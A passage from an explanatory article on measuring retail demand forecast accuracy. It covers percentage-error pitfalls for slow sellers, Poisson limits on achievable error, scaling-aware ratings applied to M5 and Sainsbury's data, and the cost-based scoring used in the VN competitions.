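| 1 | 141.7% | 129.3% | 1.10 |
| 1.33 (historical mean) | 146.9% | 137.1% | 1.17 |

A forecast of zero scores best by a wide margin on all three measures. Suilin's floor removes the sudden jump between 0 and 0.1, which makes the measure work better for software that adjusts a forecast in small steps, but it doesn't improve the true average's score. On the sMAPE and the arctangent version, the best of the four positive forecasts is 1, twice the true average.

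Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right floor depends on the scale of the data. A threshold of 0.5 hardly affects a series that reaches 1,000, but it can determine most of the scores for a series that stays between 0 and 1. As with the padded APE, the score also changes with the unit. Measuring the lubricant in litres instead of containers raises the score for a forecast of 0.1 containers from 74.8% to 189.1%, almost the same as on the ordinary sMAPE. If the company counted in thousands of containers, every denominator would be 0.6 and the measure would be the MAE multiplied by a constant. The forecast of zero would then score 0.17%, which looks almost perfect.

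They also call the measure ad hoc, because nobody has worked out which summary of the forecast distribution scores best on it. A floor set in proportion to each product's average past sales would at least give the same score in litres as in containers. But the score would depend on each product's history, which is what Kolassa and Schütz disliked about the MASE.

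## Daily grocery sales: how large a percentage error chance alone produces

Before each delivery, a supermarket chain has to decide how much of each product to send to each shop, so it needs daily forecasts for every product in every shop, not just a forecast of total monthly sales. Tichy writes that the MAPE has become a growing problem as companies forecast these smaller quantities.

*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the M5 competition of 2020, which cover 3,049 products in ten Walmart shops. Over 28 days in April and May 2016, an average product sold 404 units across the ten shops, or only 1.44 units per shop per day.

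Sales volumes per product also fall when companies widen their ranges. Paul Goodwin, in Foresight, recalls a 2006 survey with only 86 replies that suggested average MAPEs had risen from about 15% to 24% over two decades. He warns that companies had added many products in that time, so lower sales of each may have raised the percentages.

### The smallest average miss

Suppose N customers visit a shop in a day, and each has a small probability p of buying one jar of honey. Even a forecaster who knows N and p exactly can't know which customers will want honey. The number of jars sold closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = N × p, in which the probability of selling k jars is

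P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Let μ be a whole number, and let the forecast be μ. This is the median as well as the mean, so no other forecast has a lower expected absolute error. Outcomes above and below the mean contribute equally to that error:

Expected absolute error = 2 × sum of [(k − μ) × P(k)] for all k above μ

In a Poisson distribution k × P(k) equals μ × P(k − 1), so each term in the sum is μ × [P(k − 1) − P(k)]. When the terms are added up, everything cancels except μ × P(μ), and therefore

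Expected absolute error / μ = 2 × P(μ)

The average absolute error, as a share of average sales μ, is twice the probability of selling exactly the average. For large μ this is close to 0.8 / √μ, so a product has to sell four times as much for the percentage error to halve.

| Average sales | Average miss in units | Average miss as a share of average sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
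| 100 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

The last column is the WAPE that a perfect forecaster would get over many days. The MAPE would be undefined for the product in the first row, which sells nothing on 37% of days.

If honey sells an average of one jar a day in each of 100 shops, the best possible error is 74% for one shop on one day, 8% for the whole chain's daily sales and 1.5% for the chain's sales over 30 days. The forecaster knows the same amount about honey sales in all three cases.

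No single percentage target can therefore suit both fast and slow sellers. A target of 25% is impossible to meet for a product that sells one unit a day and only just possible for one that sells ten. For a product that sells 100 a day, it is three times the error that chance alone produces.

Real daily sales vary more than this model predicts, partly because customers sometimes buy more than one of an item. According to Tichy and colleagues, customers at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's buy 87.5% of items singly, 9.8% in pairs and about 1.5% in threes. With these shares, the variance is at least 16% above the Poisson value, which raises the typical miss by about 8%. For a product that sells 100 a day, the miss rises from 8.0% to 8.6% of sales. Forecasters also don't know exactly how many customers will come, which adds error. The Poisson distribution is no use for bathroom tiles,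 which sell in one large batch when somebody renovates.

Empty shelves have the opposite effect. A shop with only 12 jars can't record sales of 15, so the forecast may look better than the supposed limit.

### A shop restocked by the forecast with the lowest MAPE

Blue Yonder, where Tichy works, simulated a shop that orders five products using the daily forecast with the lowest MAPE. The calculation leaves out days without sales. The last column shows the forecast with the lowest MAPE when sales vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

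| Product | Average daily sales | MAPE of the true average | Forecast with lowest MAPE | Its MAPE | Winning forecast with extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 0.01 | 99% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Bananas | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Cashews | 1 | 23.3% | 1 | 23.3% | 1 |
| Dragon fruit | 10 | 31% | 9 | 29% | 6 |
| Aubergines | 100 | 8.11% | 99 | 8.05% | 72 |

The shop orders 100 apples for every one it sells, and too few dragon fruit and aubergines. The MAPE's upward bias for slow sellers and its downward bias for faster ones both occur in this shop.

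Blue Yonder concludes that such a shop would not survive for long. That conclusion depends partly on the ordering rule, under which the shop receives another apple every day even if yesterday's is still on the shelf. A system that subtracted existing stock would keep one apple in the shop and replace it when it sold, which is reasonable. The shortages are harder to avoid, but they are only severe in the last column. Blue Yonder calls the extra variation moderate, although it raises the MAPE of the true average for aubergines from 8% to 49%.

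### Comparing forecasts with what chance allows

Tichy and colleagues propose judging forecasts only against others of about the same size. They group the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, typically with five groups for each tenfold increase, so one group contains forecasts from about 8 to 12.6 units. For each group, they compare the actual error with the error a Poisson distribution would produce.

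The days are grouped by forecast rather than by actual sales. A group of days with high actual sales would include many on which chance had pushed sales up, so even perfect forecasts would look too low.

An artificial forecast for the M5 data shows why the grouping is necessary. Each forecast value is an average drawn from those that could plausibly have produced the actual value, so that sales follow a Poisson distribution around the forecasts. This forecast is equally good in every department, though nobody could use it in practice because it requires the actual values.

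| Department | Average daily sales | MAE | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 36.8% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 49.6% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 76.6% |

An analyst would try to improve the forecasts for Foods 3 if they looked at the MAE, or for Hobbies 2 if they looked at the WAPE, and would be wasting their time either way. Tichy and colleagues call this mistake the "naïve scaling trap".

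They then tested a real forecasting model built with LightGBM, a machine-learning program that combines many decision trees. Its WAPE was lower in Foods 3 (57%) than in Household 1 (66%), but it exceeded the artificial forecast's WAPE by 20 percentage points in Foods 3 and only 16 in Household 1. The model also did better in Household 1 in the grouped comparison.

The ratings use the ranked probability score, which judges a whole forecast distribution:

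Score = average distance between a draw from the distribution and the actual − ½ × average distance between two draws

If a forecaster gives sales of 0 and 2 a probability of 50% each and actual sales are 2, the score is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. A single-number forecast has no distance between draws, so its score is the absolute error. Tichy and colleagues divide the average score by average sales and convert the result to a rating, where 100% means the errors are no larger than a Poisson distribution would produce.

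| Forecast for the M5 data | Rating |
|---|---|
| Artificial forecast | 99.9% |
| LightGBM | 66.4% |
| Average for the same weekday over the last 28 days | 57.4% |
| Yesterday's sales | 41.0% |
| The same number for every product, shop and day | 16.4% |

They calculate a separate rating for bias, and grouping the forecasts shows biases that cancel out in the total. Using yesterday's sales as the forecast produced almost no bias overall, but forecasts of zero were too low on average and the highest forecasts were too high, because an unusually bad or good day is seldom followed by another. The method's bias rating was only 36.9%.

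### The forecasts at Sainsbury's

The larger test used next-day forecasts that Blue Yonder supplied to Sainsbury's in October 2023. Tichy and colleagues removed goods sold by weight or volume, forecasts below 0.1 and probable stockouts, which left more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day.

| Product group | Sales per product, shop and day, relative to average | WAPE | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
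| Fresh | 200% | 37% | 88.7% |
| Ambient (tins, pasta and so on) | 75% | 58% | 80.2% |
| Non-food | 29% | 75% | 79.3% |

The WAPE for non-food is twice that for fresh products, but the ratings are fairly close, so most of the difference in WAPE comes from how fast the products sell. A manager who set all three departments a 40% target would praise one department and criticise the other two for selling slower products.

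In an article on the same forecasts, Tichy (2024) reports a ranked probability score of about 60% of sales for forecasts near 1 and 5% for forecasts near 1,000. The Poisson limit is about 52% at an average of 1 and about 1.8% at an average of 1,000, so the first score is close to its limit and the second is nearly three times its limit. Tichy considers both close to the limit and the difference in quality therefore marginal, but chance explains most of the error only for the slow sellers. It explains much less of the error for the fastest ones, where a better model might still help.

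The fast sellers get a good rating anyway because the scale becomes more lenient as sales rise. Tichy and colleagues define their grades by how much more sales vary than they would under a Poisson distribution:

Variance = μ + f × μ^1.5

For the grade "good", the variance at an average of 10 is 26, compared with 10 for a Poisson distribution, so f is 0.51. At an average of 100, the same f gives a variance of about 606 and a typical error of nearly 20% of sales. Yet elsewhere the paper describes a 20% error at this volume as disappointing.

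Stefan de Kok, who runs another forecasting-software company, objects to these grades in a commentary published with Tichy's article. He finds them arbitrary and would replace them with a range from a naive forecast to an "estimated best". He points out that a product forecast to sell 100 units on one rare day falls into the same group as one that sells 100 every day, although the first is much harder to forecast. Still, he calls the method the first good approach he has seen for comparing errors across product segments.

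De Kok's simpler range would also be easier to trust, because anyone can calculate the Poisson limit from a forecast without relying on Blue Yonder's choices. Blue Yonder sells the Sainsbury's forecasts, chose the grades and has applied for patents on the method.

### How the M5 and VN1 organizers scored forecasts

The M5 organizers couldn't use percentage errors, because so many daily sales were zero. Absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero, and the aim was to forecast average demand. They therefore chose the RMSSE, which is based on squared errors, and weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars:

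Score = sum of (share of recent dollar sales × RMSSE)

They calculated this at twelve levels, from single products in single shops up to total sales, and gave each level equal weight. A method therefore could not win by forecasting only the totals well. Because of the dollar weights, a poor forecast for a product that hardly sold had little effect on the score.

Nicolas Vandeput chose something simpler for VN1, a 2024 competition to forecast 13 weeks of online sales for more than 15,000 combinations of product and location:

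Score = WAPE + |sum of (forecast − actual)| / sum of actuals

He writes in Foresight that he uses this score with all his clients because it is a good compromise between complexity and business value. Forecasting zero for everything gives a very poor score of 200%, because the second term, the bias, adds 100% to the 100% from the first term.

The bias term adds up the errors across all products before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If two products each sell 100 units, forecasts of 150 and 50 give a score of 50%, while forecasts of 150 for both give 100%. The bias term can therefore be zero even when a company has too much of one product and too little of another.

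The winners scored 46.4%. How good that is depends on how fast the products sold, so comparing it with the benchmarks is more informative. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. It included the busy year-end weeks, so it was far too high for January to April. The naive forecast scored 50.7%, and someone who submitted it finished 12th among more than 250 entrants. Vandeput thinks it would probably have done worse if the test had taken place a few weeks later.

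### Scoring the cost of stock and missed sales

Unlike these scores, the measure proposed in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) distinguishes an unsold tin from a missed sale. It treats each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary warehouse and each actual value as a withdrawal from it. Units that arrive too early cost money to store, while customers have to wait for those that arrive too late.

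In period t, the cost is

α₁ × sum of (missing units × periods they have been missing) + α₂ × sum of (surplus units × periods they have been in stock)

where α₁ is the weight of a missing unit and α₂ that of a unit in stock. The measure is the average of these costs over all periods. Martin and colleagues recommend weights that add up to 1, but a company can use its own costs in money instead.

The example has 14 periods, with demand for 8 units in period 9. Model A forecasts all 8 units one period early, in period 8. Model B forecasts 4 units in period 8 and none in period 9. Both models are exactly right in all other periods.

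| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| RMSE | 3.02 | 2.39 |
| MAPE | infinite | infinite |
| Cost measure (α₁ = 0.75, α₂ = 0.25) | 0.14 | 2.00 |

The MAE counts Model A's mistake twice, as 8 units too many in one period and 8 too few in the next. In the warehouse, the mistake only means that 8 units sit in stock for one period. Model B never supplies the other 4 units, so some customers are always waiting. Model B would get the better score only if keeping a unit in stock cost more than nine times as much as being one unit short.

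Unlike a percentage error, the cost measure requires cost weights and the order in which the errors occurred. It also assumes that customers wait for missing items, which may be true for the car parts that Martin and colleagues studied. Supermarket customers usually buy something else, so the shop loses the sale once and has no outstanding order to fill later. The penalty also grows each period, with four missing units costing 3, then 6, then 9. A company would have to check whether its own costs rise like this.

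Vandeput's next competition, VN2, scored costs directly and assumed that customers do not wait for out-of-stock products. Szabłowski (2026) describes the data and his winning entry in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*. The entrants ordered groceries once a week for 599 combinations of product and shop, and each order took two weeks to arrive. About 43% of past weekly sales figures were zero. Each lost sale cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2.

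With these costs, an extra unit of stock saves 1.0 if somebody wants it and costs 0.2 if nobody does. It is worth having until the probability that demand will not exceed the stock reaches

1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2) = 83.3%

The table applies this rule to a product whose weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 10.

| Stock at start of week | MAPE if used as the forecast | Lost sales per week | Units left over | Weekly cost |
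|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 1.79 | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 13 | 51% | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.99 |

A forecast of 9 units has the lowest MAPE, but stocking 13 units costs about half as much as stocking 9. The lower cost doesn't make 13 a better forecast of average sales, so a shop needs both a forecast and a rule for turning it into an order.

Szabłowski kept the two separate. He trained his forecasting model on squared errors and chose its settings by MAE, then set the stock for the week of delivery at

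Target stock = forecast + 0.967 × φ × √forecast

In a normal distribution, the required 83.3% of values lie below the point 0.967 standard deviations above the mean. The square root of the forecast is the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution with that forecast as its mean, and φ adjusts it to match the model's observed errors. Szabłowski chose the φ that gave the lowest total cost on past data. If the forecast is 9 and φ is 1, the target is about 12 units, so a shop that expects to have 5 left orders 7.

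His total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the organizers' benchmark of €4,334. The benchmark used a different forecast and ordering rule, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from better forecasting. A study of three Belgian food companies, summarized in Foresight, found that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better stock decisions. For products with smoother sales, predicting the best order quantity directly could save a substantial amount.

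A shop's own costs may also be too narrow a measure. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2018) note that forecasts that change a lot from one period to the next make orders swing, and that these swings can grow as they pass back to suppliers. In VN2, supply was unlimited and erratic orders carried no charge.

Most shops also don't know their costs as precisely as the VN2 entrants did. Szabłowski writes that companies rarely observe the cost of a shortage or of holding stock directly, and that both can vary by product and shop. These costs affect how much a shop should stock. If a leftover unit cost as much as a lost sale, the best stock in the table would be 10 units instead of 13.
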